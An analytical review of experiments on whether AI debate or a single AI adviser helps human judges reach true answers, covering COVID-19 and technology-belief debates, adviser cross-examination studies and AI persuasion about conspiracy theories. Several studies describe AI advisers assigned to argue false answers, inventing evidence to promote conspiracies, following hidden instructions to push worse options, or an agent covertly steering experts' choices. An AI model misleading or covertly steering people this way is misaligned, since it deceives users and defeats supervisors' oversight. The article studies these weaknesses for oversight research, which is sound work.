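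The size of the gap between the groups depends on the experimenters' decision to assign the consultant the wrong answer about half the time. If the consultant had usually been right, the mainstream judges' readiness to agree would have reduced their accuracy less.

Let q be the share of sessions in which the consultant is right. If judges kept siding with right and wrong consultants at the same rates as in the experiment, their final accuracy would be

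mainstream accuracy = 0.86q + 0.29(1 − q)

skeptical accuracy = 0.82q + 0.47(1 − q)

At q = 0.5, these formulas give about 57% for mainstream judges and 64% for skeptical judges, close to the actual results. The figure for mainstream judges is slightly off because they happened to get slightly more wrong consultants than right ones. The formulas give the same result for both groups when q is about 0.81. Above that, mainstream judges do slightly better, but this difference depends on the 4-point gap in how often the groups accepted right answers, which may be due to chance.

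The calculation assumes that judges wouldn't change how readily they agree if the consultant were more reliable, but they might well trust it more if they noticed that it was usually right. Still, the result shows that consultancy doesn't always favor skeptics. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, consultants free to choose their side were right more than 81% of the time on some types of task and less often on others. Whether a judge's readiness to agree helps or hurts can therefore depend on how reliable the consultant is.

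Rahman and colleagues later published a version of the paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS that adds human judgments of claims about climate change. In its abstract, debate leads consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The 10-point lead is the COVID-19 result for both belief groups combined. On climate, debate led by 3.8 points. But the climate consultants argued for the answer they preferred and were right 92.5% of the time, so the experiment compared debate with something much closer to ordinary AI assistance.

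If climate judges had treated consultants as the COVID-19 judges did, a consultant who was right 92.5% of the time would have brought mainstream judges to about 82% accuracy and skeptical judges to about 79%. Both figures are well above what either group achieved in the COVID-19 debates. Debate still led to higher accuracy than consultancy on climate, so either judges did considerably better in the climate debates, or they were less willing to accept a consultant's answer when it was right. The COVID-19 rates evidently can't be applied unchanged to another subject.

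The abstract gives separate figures for the two belief groups only on COVID-19: 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for skeptical ones. It describes the larger figure as "up to" 15.2, which suggests that mainstream judges had a smaller advantage on climate. That would not be surprising, because so few consultants on that topic were wrong and could have misled them.

### Confident and unsure judges

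Rahman and colleagues also combined the two belief groups and sorted sessions by the judge's initial confidence. This table's figures for accuracy before each protocol are calculated from their correction rates, harm rates and final accuracy.

| Initial confidence | Protocol | Accuracy before → after | Correction rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | Debate | 56.7% → 76.7% | 61.5% | 11.8% |
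| Low (0–40) | Consultancy | 49.1% → 56.4% | 53.6% | 40.7% |
| Moderate (40–70) | Debate | 56.0% → 66.7% | 50.0% | 20.2% |
| Moderate (40–70) | Consultancy | 55.1% → 56.3% | 46.5% | 35.6% |
| Strong (70–100) | Debate | 69.9% → 70.7% | 33.3% | 13.1% |
| Strong (70–100) | Consultancy | 68.5% → 63.4% | 41.9% | 26.7% |

Debate raised accuracy by 20 percentage points for judges who began with low confidence, 11 for those with moderate confidence and only 1 for those who were already sure. Across all 448 debates, judges finished with 31 more right answers than they began with. Judges with low or moderate confidence accounted for 29 of these, though they judged only about half of the debates.

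This is roughly what Bayes' rule predicts if the debate provides modest evidence. Confident judges also had fewer wrong answers to correct, because about 70% of their first answers were right.

Among confident judges, debate still beat consultancy by 7 points, but only because consultancy made them less accurate. Debate corrected fewer of their mistakes than consultancy did. Biased assimilation could produce this pattern, but the difference in corrections may be due to chance, since it is based on about 70 wrong answers under each protocol and has a p-value of 0.29.

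Harm depended less on judges' initial confidence. Across all confidence bands, including the highest, judges who started with the right answer abandoned it 12% to 20% of the time after debate and 27% to 41% of the time after consultancy.

### How confident judges became

Counting right answers doesn't measure changes in judges' confidence, so Rahman and colleagues calculated a truth-aligned confidence shift. It compares a judge's confidence before and after the protocol, weighted by whether the answer was right. A positive shift means movement toward the truth.

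Debate shifted mainstream judges by an average of 15.3 points and skeptical judges by 14.6, so it helped both groups about equally on this measure too. Consultancy shifted mainstream judges by an average of −12.6 points and skeptical judges by 6.9. Because the two measures agree, the pattern is less likely to have come from a few nearly undecided judges who happened to cross the line between true and false.

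Among mainstream judges whose answers were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0 points under consultancy and 9.9 under debate. Accuracy alone doesn't measure this harm. A supervisor who becomes more confident in a wrong answer has less reason to ask a colleague or look for more evidence.

The researchers measured calibration, or how well confidence matches accuracy, with the Brier score. It treats a confidence of 80 as an 80% chance that the answer is right. If the answer is right, the score is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and if it is wrong, the score is (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64. The overall score is the average over all answers, and lower is better. Someone who always said 50% would get 0.25.

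Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231 (lower is better), while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Judges would have scored better after consultancy if they had reported a confidence of 50 every time. After debate they did slightly better than that, but they were still overconfident, especially when their confidence was above 80.

The starting scores may make judges look worse than they were. Judges chose between two answers but rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and anyone who thought their answer had a 20% chance of being right should have chosen the other one. A rating of 20 probably meant "I'm guessing." Judges with low initial confidence were right about half the time, which the Brier score counts as underconfidence. This problem affects both protocols, so it is unlikely to explain why one improved the score and the other worsened it.

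### Whether debate made the groups equal

Rahman and colleagues conclude that debate "equalizes performance across belief groups while consultancy favors skeptical views." They base this on regressions that account for differences between individual judges and for characteristics such as experience with AI. Under consultancy, mainstream judges' odds of a correct final answer were 0.70 times those of skeptical judges (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 1.10). Under debate, the ratio was 1.10 (0.71 to 1.71). Both intervals include 1, the value for equal odds, and a direct test of whether judges' beliefs changed the protocol's effect was also inconclusive.

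The final scores after debate were indeed close, but they were about as close before it. In the debate sessions, mainstream judges led by 2.2 points before the debate and by 2.1 points after it, so "equalizes" wrongly suggests that debate closed a gap. Consultancy did change the groups' relative positions, turning a 4-point lead for mainstream judges into an 8-point lead for skeptical ones.

The choice of judges for the debates makes the comparison between protocols less reliable. The researchers dropped 17 people after consultancy, and those who stayed had given better explanations and had more practice. Their first answers in the debates were only slightly more accurate than those in consultancy, so they probably didn't know much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. If the people dropped included the mainstream judges who had agreed most readily with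 wrong consultants, dropping them would account for some of the 15.2 points. Comparing the same 51 judges under both protocols would remove this problem, although the effect of practice would remain. The difference in deference is more reliable because all 68 judges took part in consultancy.

A more basic difficulty is that the belief labels barely predicted whether a judge would start with the right answer. Across both protocols, mainstream judges did so in 64% of sessions and skeptical judges in 61%.

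The content of the claims helps explain this. A person's opinion of vaccines gives little guidance on whether talking releases droplets that hang in the air for eight to 14 minutes, or whether flight led bats to evolve protection against viruses. On other claims, such as the one about cloth masks, a mainstream view may lead to the wrong answer.

The equal gains from debate are weak evidence against amplification, because the two groups started out almost equally accurate. The experiment did find that people with different general views can respond very differently to a single misleading adviser, even when they are about equally well informed on the question. To test whether debate helps people who start out wrong as much as everyone else, researchers would need claims on which one group does start out wrong.

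## An experiment with judges who start right or wrong

In the COVID-19 study, people's general views barely predicted whether they would start with the right answer. Carro and colleagues wrote claims for which general views would matter. Before a debate, judges with a true general belief about a technology (grounded judges) got 61.7% of specific questions right, while those with a false one (erroneous judges) got 20.0%. After the debate, grounded judges got 70.2% right and erroneous judges got 44.4%.

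Erroneous judges gained 24 points and grounded judges gained 9, which is the opposite of amplification. But debate corrected about a third of the wrong answers in both groups, so erroneous judges gained more mainly because they had more wrong answers to correct.

### How a general belief classified the judges

The experiment covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image biological molecules, exascale supercomputers and images of black holes. For each, the researchers wrote one true and one false general statement, then ten pairs of specific statements.

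On supersonic aircraft, the true general statement was that humans have developed aircraft that can reach the speed of sound. The false one was that nobody has done so reliably, and a participant who chose it counted as an erroneous judge. The participant then chose between two specific statements about the 1970s. The one labeled true was that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights. The one labeled false was that the country paid for exploratory research and gave up after concluding that such flights weren't viable. Someone who doubts that the aircraft exist has a reason to prefer the false statement.

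General and specific beliefs were fairly loosely linked, matching (both true or both false) 67% of the time. Across all conditions, grounded judges chose the right specific statement about 65% of the time before seeing any arguments, and erroneous judges about 30%.

Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, played the consultant and both debaters. Each debater wrote three turns of up to 100 words without knowing what the judge believed. Each also had to stay consistent with the general statement behind its answer, so a debate about US policy became one about whether supersonic aircraft existed. In a published example, one debater cited Concorde, the British-French airliner, and a 1973 American ban on civil supersonic flight. The other argued that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

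Participants recruited through Prolific stated their general belief, chose a specific statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then either read a finished debate or questioned a consultant, and answered again. Each person took part in only one session, so practice could not affect the results as it might have in the COVID-19 study. But consultancy judges could ask questions and debate judges could not, so the presence of an opponent was not the only difference between the protocols.

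The study produced 507 human judgments across five conditions. Judges working alone made 261 of them: 80 in consultancy, 92 in ordinary debate and 89 in a version that ended with a question about a different claim. In the other two conditions, judges then discussed the debate with other people or with AI models.

### Similar correction rates, unequal gains

Carro and colleagues report percentages, which convert exactly into numbers of people.

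| Group and protocol | Judges | Accuracy before → after | Correction rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, debate | 47 | 61.7% → 70.2% | 6 of 18 (33%) | 2 of 29 (7%) |
| Erroneous, debate | 45 | 20.0% → 44.4% | 13 of 36 (36%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| Grounded, consultancy | 48 | 60.4% → 58.3% | 10 of 19 (53%) | 11 of 29 (38%) |
| Erroneous, consultancy | 32 | 37.5% → 34.4% | 6 of 20 (30%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |

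Debate corrected 33% of the grounded judges' wrong answers and 36% of the erroneous judges'. If both groups had had exactly the same rates, namely the combined correction rate of 35% (19 of 54) and the combined harm rate of 11% (4 of 38), their different starting points would still have produced very different gains:

grounded judges: 0.38 × 35% − 0.62 × 11% ≈ 7 points

erroneous judges: 0.80 × 35% − 0.20 × 11% ≈ 26 points

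The actual gains were 8.5 and 24.4 points. Starting accuracy can therefore explain the whole difference between the groups. There is no sign that debate was better or worse at changing the minds of people with false general beliefs.

The samples are too small to show that the correction rates were equal. With only 18 wrong answers among the grounded judges, their true correction rate could plausibly be from about 16% to 56%. The harm rates are even less certain, since only two people in each group gave up a right answer.

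Judges in the two discussion conditions also read a debate and answered alone before talking to anyone. Including them brings the total to 324 debates. Across these, debate corrected 24 of 64 wrong answers from grounded judges (38%) and 34 of 103 from erroneous judges (33%), so the rates are still close. Accuracy rose from 65% to 70% for grounded judges and from 28% to 44% for erroneous judges.

The larger set does suggest a difference in harm. Grounded judges abandoned 14 of 117 right answers (12%), and erroneous judges abandoned 11 of 40 (28%). An erroneous judge who starts with the right specific answer holds it despite a general belief that points the other way. Some of these answers were probably guesses, which a debater arguing for the false statement would have overturned more easily.

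### How strong the evidence for each gain is

Across both groups, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, the only significant change in accuracy among the single-judge results. Carro and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares only the numbers of people who switched answers in each direction. Nineteen people switched to the right answer and four to the wrong one, giving a p-value of 0.028 after correction for the many tests in the study.

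Among erroneous judges, 13 switched to the right answer and 2 to the wrong one. This gain is not significant after correction (p = 0.163). The uncorrected p-value is about 0.007, which is the chance of a split at least this lopsided if judges were equally likely to switch either way. The correction is a sensible guard against picking out lucky results, but the lack of significance doesn't show that debate did nothing for these judges. The evidence of a gain is much weaker for grounded judges, of whom six switched to the right answer and two to the wrong one.

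Neither test compares the two groups with each other. The researchers chose their sample size with that comparison in mind but do not report its result.

The 16-point average gain depends on the mix of judges. To get roughly equal numbers of grounded and erroneous judges, the researchers randomly removed some members of a group when it was too large. The gain would have been about 9 points if all the judges had been grounded and about 24 if all had been erroneous. This average therefore can't be used to predict how much debate would help a workforce in which, say, nine people in ten hold the true belief.

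Even after the larger gain, erroneous judges were right only 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The result is statistically compatible with 50%, and three more corrections would have taken them past it, but they scored below 50% after every protocol in the study. If a developer had used only these judges to choose answers for training, the best estimate is that debate would have reduced the number of wrong choices, but most choices would still have been wrong.

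### Many changed answers under consultancy

Judges switched answers more often after hearing a single consultant (34 of 80, or 43%) than after a debate (23 of 92, or 25%). But the consultancy switches nearly canceled out, with 16 judges moving to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one.

Consultancy and debate compared much as they did in the COVID-19 study. Overall, judges corrected 41% of their wrong answers with consultancy, slightly more than the 35% they corrected with debate. But they also abandoned 44% of their right answers with consultancy and only 11% with debate, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in a thousand. In both studies, having an opponent helped mainly because judges kept more of their right answers.

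Rahman and colleagues found that consultancy helped skeptical judges and hurt mainstream ones. In this experiment, judges who started right and judges who started wrong both lost 2 or 3 points, which amounts to one person in each group. The skeptics may have benefited because they habitually doubt official accounts, whereas someone who has never heard of exascale computing can be wrong about it without distrusting its experts.

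General beliefs may also have made some arguments easier to accept in consultancy. Consultants corrected 53% of grounded judges' wrong answers but only 30% of erroneous judges'. They overturned 38% of grounded judges' right answers and 58% of erroneous judges'. Each group thus moved more readily toward answers that fit its general belief. However, each percentage is based on between 12 and 29 people, and Carro and colleagues do not give separate results for consultants assigned the right and the wrong answer. The same pattern would appear if erroneous judges faced more consultants defending wrong answers.

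### Confidence without accuracy

Consultancy raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, although their accuracy fell slightly. Debate raised average confidence from 58 to 68. Overconfidence was worst among judges who started out wrong and went through consultancy, who were 74% confident but 34% accurate afterward.

Older experiments found the same effect of hearing only one side. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, asked students to predict how many of 20 jurors would side with the plaintiff in a legal case. Some students read both sides' arguments and others read only one side's. Those who read one side leaned toward it and gave narrower ranges for their predictions, even though they were repeatedly told that the jurors had read both. Asking students to rate the relative strength of the other side greatly reduced the bias.

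Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, gave 1,261 people an article about whether two schools should merge. People who saw only the arguments for one option were more confident in their recommendation (71 out of 100) than those who saw both sides (65). When some of the first group then read the missing arguments, their confidence fell to 67. A story with no opposition is more coherent, and people seem to treat coherence as a sign of truth.

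After debate, erroneous judges were slightly more confident than grounded judges (70 against 66), despite being right far less often. In a pool of debate and discussion judges, Carro and colleagues found that keeping only answers given with at least 85% confidence raised accuracy from 61% to 75%, but discarded nearly three quarters of the answers. Confidence therefore helped identify correct answers across the whole pool, but a developer could not have used each group's average confidence to tell which group held the false belief.

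### A related claim that nobody debated

If a debate about American policy convinces someone that supersonic airliners existed, that person should also do better on other questions about these planes. To test this, Carro and colleagues had 89 judges read a debate on one claim and then answer a question about another claim on the same topic. After the policy debate, for example, the question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. The debate would not cover the accident, but a judge who had learned about Concorde could work out the likely answer.

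| Group | Judges | First claim, before the debate | Related claim, after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 41 | 73.2% | 70.7% |
| Erroneous | 48 | 31.3% | 47.9% |
| All | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |

The researchers conclude that the benefit of debate appears to transfer to related claims. Their main evidence is that final accuracy was nearly the same as in the ordinary debates (58.4% against 57.6%). This is weak evidence, because the margin of error is about 14 points and these judges started 9 points higher. A test of whether the overall accuracy of 58.4% differed from chance was also inconclusive.

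Erroneous judges should be compared against a baseline of about 30%, not 50%, because their false belief steers them toward false answers. Across the study, they got only about 30% of specific questions right before any debate, so they should have scored about the same on the related claim if nothing had transferred. If the debate had fully replaced their general belief with the true one, they might have reached the grounded judges' 65%. They scored 48%, about halfway between, and a result that far above 30% is unlikely to be luck alone.

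The related question may simply have been easier, which could explain the result without transfer. Nobody answered it before the debate, so there is no baseline to rule this out. Grounded judges scored a few points above their usual 65% on it, which is consistent with it being slightly easier. The researchers also didn't ask about the general belief again after the debate, so they can't show that it had changed.

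A control group would help. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested how much people's belief in a conspiracy theory would fall even if they didn't discuss it, by having 203 believers talk to an AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Here, some judges could have read a debate about black holes before answering the question about the accident.

Some transfer would fit other findings in psychology. *Anchored and Propagated Updating Within Pseudoscientific Belief Systems* found that feedback on one pseudoscientific belief also changed others, in proportion to how closely people's answers about them were associated, though participants remained partly anchored to their initial beliefs. Since the match between general and specific beliefs was only 67%, a debate would probably help less with a related claim than with the claim being debated.

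Learning a fact that bears on several questions is different from learning to judge arguments. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, had 67 people discuss real and fake news items with an AI over a month. The conversations made people 21% more accurate, on average, on the items they discussed. When they judged new items without the AI's help, they did 15.3% worse in the fourth week than at the start. The news items had no common topic, so correcting a belief about one did little to help people judge the next.

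### Weak beliefs and doubtful labels

The judges in this experiment had little attachment to their beliefs. Their average confidence before the ordinary debates was 55 for grounded judges and 61 for erroneous ones, and questions such as whether exoplanets exist rarely affect people's friendships or politics. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics because earlier debate research had covered stronger beliefs and because confirmation bias varies with familiarity.

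Weak beliefs should be the easiest to correct. Judges who were less confident at the start gained about 4 points more than the rest, though this difference could be due to chance. The difference was much larger in the COVID-19 debates, where judges who were already sure gained almost nothing. A correction rate of about one in three may therefore be too high to expect for people committed to a false belief.

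The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no experts in the relevant fields checked them. Some labels are open to dispute. One general statement labeled true is that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs. Whether this is true depends on what counts as an organ, since printing tissue is much easier than printing a working heart. A well-informed person could reject the statement and be classed as an erroneous judge.

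The supersonic item has a similar problem. The US government paid for a supersonic airliner project at Boeing until Congress ended the funding in 1971, so the statement labeled false is close to something that happened. By the dates in the published debate, the American ban came three years before Concorde's first commercial service, so it is hard to say that the ban constrained an existing market. A judge who knew this history might have good reasons to choose the answer labeled false.

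The debater defending that answer could have used Boeing's project as its main evidence. Instead, the rule about general statements committed it to denying that reliable supersonic aircraft existed, a claim that one mention of Concorde could refute. A dishonest AI free to choose its own argument would probably have picked a better one, and might have kept more of the initially wrong judges on its side.

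## Experiments with a single AI adviser

When nobody argues against an AI adviser, a judge's trust in it may matter more than the judge's prior beliefs about the question. A judge who trusts it completely will adopt its answer, whatever they thought before.

A judge who accepts every answer from the adviser ends up exactly as accurate as the adviser. If the adviser is right 75% of the time, a judge who would have scored 40% alone gains 35 points, one who would have scored 70% gains 5, and one who would have scored 90% loses 15. Full trust in a good adviser therefore helps the least accurate judges most, which is the opposite of amplification. But it provides no oversight, because the judge catches none of the adviser's mistakes. Judges who evaluate the adviser's answers should at least be more accurate than the adviser alone.

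Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes. The two can combine when a judge assumes that the AI is probably right and then tries to confirm its answer.

### Questioning an adviser that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants gave a first answer with a probability, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. The researchers had asked the model every question beforehand, and chose each person's four so that it had answered exactly three correctly. They told participants only that the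 model was correct most of the time, and gave them tips on cross-examining it.

Participants scored 55% before the conversations and 71% afterward. They still scored lower than the model did on its own (75%), and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007).

The model was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and participants got 72 of these right. To reach 71% overall, they must also have got about 473 of the 576 questions the model answered correctly, so they rejected roughly 100 correct answers while avoiding 72 wrong ones.

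Oversight succeeded in 40 of the 72 cases, in which participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the right answer from its replies. These 40 cases make up about a fifth of the model's errors. In another 20, the model gave the right answer when the participant asked. The remaining 12 involved slips, outside knowledge or conversations that produced nothing useful.

If judges kept accepting right answers 82% of the time and overturning wrong ones 38% of the time, they would be more accurate than their adviser only if the adviser was right less than about 68% of the time. With an adviser that was right 95% of the time, they would be right about 80% of the time. People would probably challenge a better adviser less often, but they would also catch fewer of its errors as a result.

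Before the conversations, half the participants read two arguments that the model had written, one for each answer. This made them more cautious. On average, their odds on the model's original answer rose by a factor of 2.9, compared with 5.0 for people who had not read the arguments. Final accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved.

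When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate (p < 0.001). That comparison was unplanned, however, and a planned test found no sign that the arguments helped people distinguish the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Greater caution toward all of the model's answers could explain both results, because it raises accuracy when the model is wrong and lowers it when the model is right.

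### Research that confirmed wrong answers

Participants in that experiment could consult only the model, for about seven minutes per question. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 British freelancers more time and access to outside sources. Each answered 48 questions on the same subjects over several weeks. For each one, they stated an initial probability, read an answer from GPT-4, revised their probability, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the questions and wrong on 12. Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

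Participants with these research questions scored 73% and those without them scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. They would have scored 75% by accepting every answer. Specialists who reviewed the research questions for the 12 wrong answers thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert toward the truth.

Participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Many took the answer as confirmed when they found nothing that contradicted it. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided."

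This reasoning is partly right. Suppose a person thinks the AI's answer has a 75% chance of being right, and believes that their search would expose a wrong answer with probability d and would never count against a right one. Finding nothing should then multiply the odds that the AI is right by 1/(1 − d). Their confidence should rise from 75% to 86% if d is 50%, but only to 77% if d is 10%. People who overestimate their ability to find errors will therefore become too confident when they find none.

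People who judged the reliability of their own searches realistically would become more confident in some wrong answers, but they would recognize enough others as wrong that their average log-odds on wrong answers would fall. In this experiment the average rose, so participants must have trusted their research too much or found sources that misled them.

The overall figures look better because GPT-4 was usually right, so participants who grew more confident in it usually grew more confident in the correct answer. The research stage roughly doubled the odds that participants answered correctly. But a supervisor trying to find the 12 errors would have been less able to do so after the research than before it.

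### What people already knew

An earlier study had more encouraging results. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable model outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. The questions came from MMLU, which tests academic and professional knowledge, and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long stories. The researchers suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

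Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts and proposed a simpler explanation, which is that people may have answered the MMLU questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. On MMLU, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they were most accurate when they sent none. This pattern did not appear on QuALITY, where people had no knowledge of their own to use because five minutes per question was too little time to read the story.

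This is suggestive rather than conclusive, since hard questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. But simple arithmetic shows that the proposed strategy could beat both the person and the model without any evaluation of the model's arguments. Let k be the share of questions on which a person has a confident true belief, e the share on which they have a confident false one, and m the model's accuracy. If the person defers on everything else, and the model is equally accurate on every kind of question, then

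accuracy = k + (1 − k − e)m

gain over the model alone = k(1 − m) − em

The table compares two invented judges, who choose among four options as in MMLU and guess when they have neither a belief nor a model.

| Judge | Alone | With a model right 65% of the time | With a model right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows 40%, no false beliefs | 55% | 79% | 97% |
| Knows 40%, confidently wrong on 20% | 50% | 66% | 78% |

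With the weaker model, the first judge gains 24 points and the second gains 16. This amplification occurs without either judge misreading any evidence, because the second judge never consults the model on the questions where the model could correct a false belief. With the stronger model, the first judge beats the model by only 2 points, while the second scores 17 points below it.

Overriding the model improves accuracy only if a person's confident answers are right more often than the model's. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants*, people's most confident answers were right just 55% of the time. They would be more accurate if they deferred to a model that was right 65% of the time, though, being confident, they would feel no need to.

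### Experts and an agent with a random preference

Experts should be harder to sway in their own field. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) tested 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect. Each worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate whether an advisory program had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and then recommended extending or ending the program.

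The analysis required four choices between defensible options, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and participants did not know that its preference was random.

People chose the option the agent preferred 86% of the time. Someone who ignored the agent would have matched it about half the time, so a better measure of its influence is how much more often people chose an option when the agent favored it than when it favored the other. That difference was 72 percentage points. The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a weaker effect of 17 points, which may have been due to chance (p = 0.069). But its preferences on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61%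 for always guessing the more common one.

Having a prior view gave people limited protection against the agent's influence. Among people who had already taken a side on one of the four choices, those the agent then disagreed with were 53 percentage points more likely to switch than those it agreed with.

According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, research experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. With 50 participants, the trial could have missed all but large differences. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This makes the plan a weaker safeguard against flexible analysis than usual, but an effect of 72 points is too large to come from that flexibility.

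The trial cannot show that deferring made the experts less accurate, because the choices had no right answer. The agent seems to have helped considerably with other parts of the work. 凤凰网 reports serious flaws in method or code in 55% of analyses without AI and 6% of those with it. An adviser may therefore reduce the errors that anybody could check while settling questions that were supposed to depend on the expert's judgment.

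Most participants did not acknowledge this influence. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When participants explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent. The Transmitter describes a similar result from research on real estate agents, whose valuations followed manipulated listing prices as closely as students' did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the real estate agents mostly denied it. Supervisors' own reports are therefore a poor measure of how much they relied on an AI.

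Other evidence on expertise is mixed. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals took the same data-science assessment with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of it but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. People with more expertise finished less but more often broke the task down and examined the agent's output. But in a study of 50 mammogram readers described in The Transmitter, the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they used automated detection. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, experience in medicine, law or invented languages made no detectable difference.

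These samples are too small to settle the question. One plausible reading is that expertise protects people when they use it to check the work, which takes time, but helps little when they only glance at an answer and find it reasonable.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Persuasion experiments have tested single advisers on much larger samples. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had over 2,000 people each discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Belief fell even among people whose conspiracy beliefs were entrenched and important to their identity.

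That is surprising if people discount a source that contradicts them. These believers had good reason to think the AI was unreliable, yet many moved toward its position. Distrust may reduce how much people with strong beliefs learn from an AI, but it evidently doesn't always prevent it.

However, every AI in that study argued against the conspiracy theory, so the results would be just as good if people accepted whatever an AI told them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had the AI argue for the theory in half of the conversations. Their 3,996 American participants each named a theory they were unsure about. An automated fact-check classified about nine in ten of these theories as false. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

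| AI adviser | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to argue accurately | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

All of these models except the version told to argue accurately were allowed to invent evidence, and none of those showed a consistent advantage for the truth. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but left it about as effective at refuting them. A seventh adviser, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and lowered belief by 14 points. The truth had an advantage with these two advisers largely because of how they behaved, rather than because people became better at spotting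 falsehoods.

One result suggested that arguments against conspiracy theories were more persuasive than arguments for them. With the first version of GPT-4o, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points toward the AI's position, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

Checking individual facts would offer only partial protection. In the GPT-4o studies, even the most accurate quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations raised belief by 5 to 12 points. An AI can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

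### Initial belief and trust in AI

The 2024 conspiracy study concerned believers, while the 2026 conspiracy study accepted only people whose initial belief lay between 25 and 75. In the 2026 study's first experiment, initial belief averaged 55, so a fall of 12 points took a typical participant to 43, from belief to disbelief. A believer who started at 90 and lost 20% of that belief would end at 72 and still believe the theory. Counting only people who switched from belief to disbelief would therefore miss this 18-point fall, even though it is larger than the 12-point one.

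The 2026 study also cannot show whether an AI could persuade firm skeptics to believe a conspiracy theory or strengthen the beliefs of people who were already sure.

Attitudes toward AI were the strongest predictors of how much people's beliefs changed, among the personal characteristics examined. Costello and colleagues estimated each person's "swing", the expected rise in belief when the AI promoted the theory plus the expected fall when it argued against it. The average swing was 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most persuadable quarter. People with one standard deviation more trust in AI had swings 5.4 points larger, while people who used AI often had swings about 4 points smaller. Political views, religiosity and age were not reliably associated with the swing.

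Trust thus made people easier both to correct and to mislead. Mainstream judges in the COVID-19 study may have been easier to mislead for the same reason, since they sided with wrong consultants more often than skeptical judges did.

People can find an adviser helpful even when it doesn't deserve their trust. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional decisions. Each decision had one best option, but some advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse one. Those advisers raised the odds that people preferred the worse option by a factor of roughly five to eight, yet between 76% and 87% of participants called them helpful, depending on the adviser and the type of decision.

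### What persuasion cannot show about accuracy

Persuasion studies measure how much people change their beliefs, which improves accuracy only if the change is toward the truth. A gullible person and a careful one can produce the same result when the AI always argues for the correct side. If it argues equally often for each side, the changes can cancel out, as they nearly did in the consultancies on unfamiliar technologies.

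Nearly all the conspiracy theories in the 2026 study were false, so someone who rejected every one on principle would have scored very well without weighing any evidence. A test of judgment needs true and false claims that sound about equally plausible, and an adviser who is sometimes wrong about each kind.

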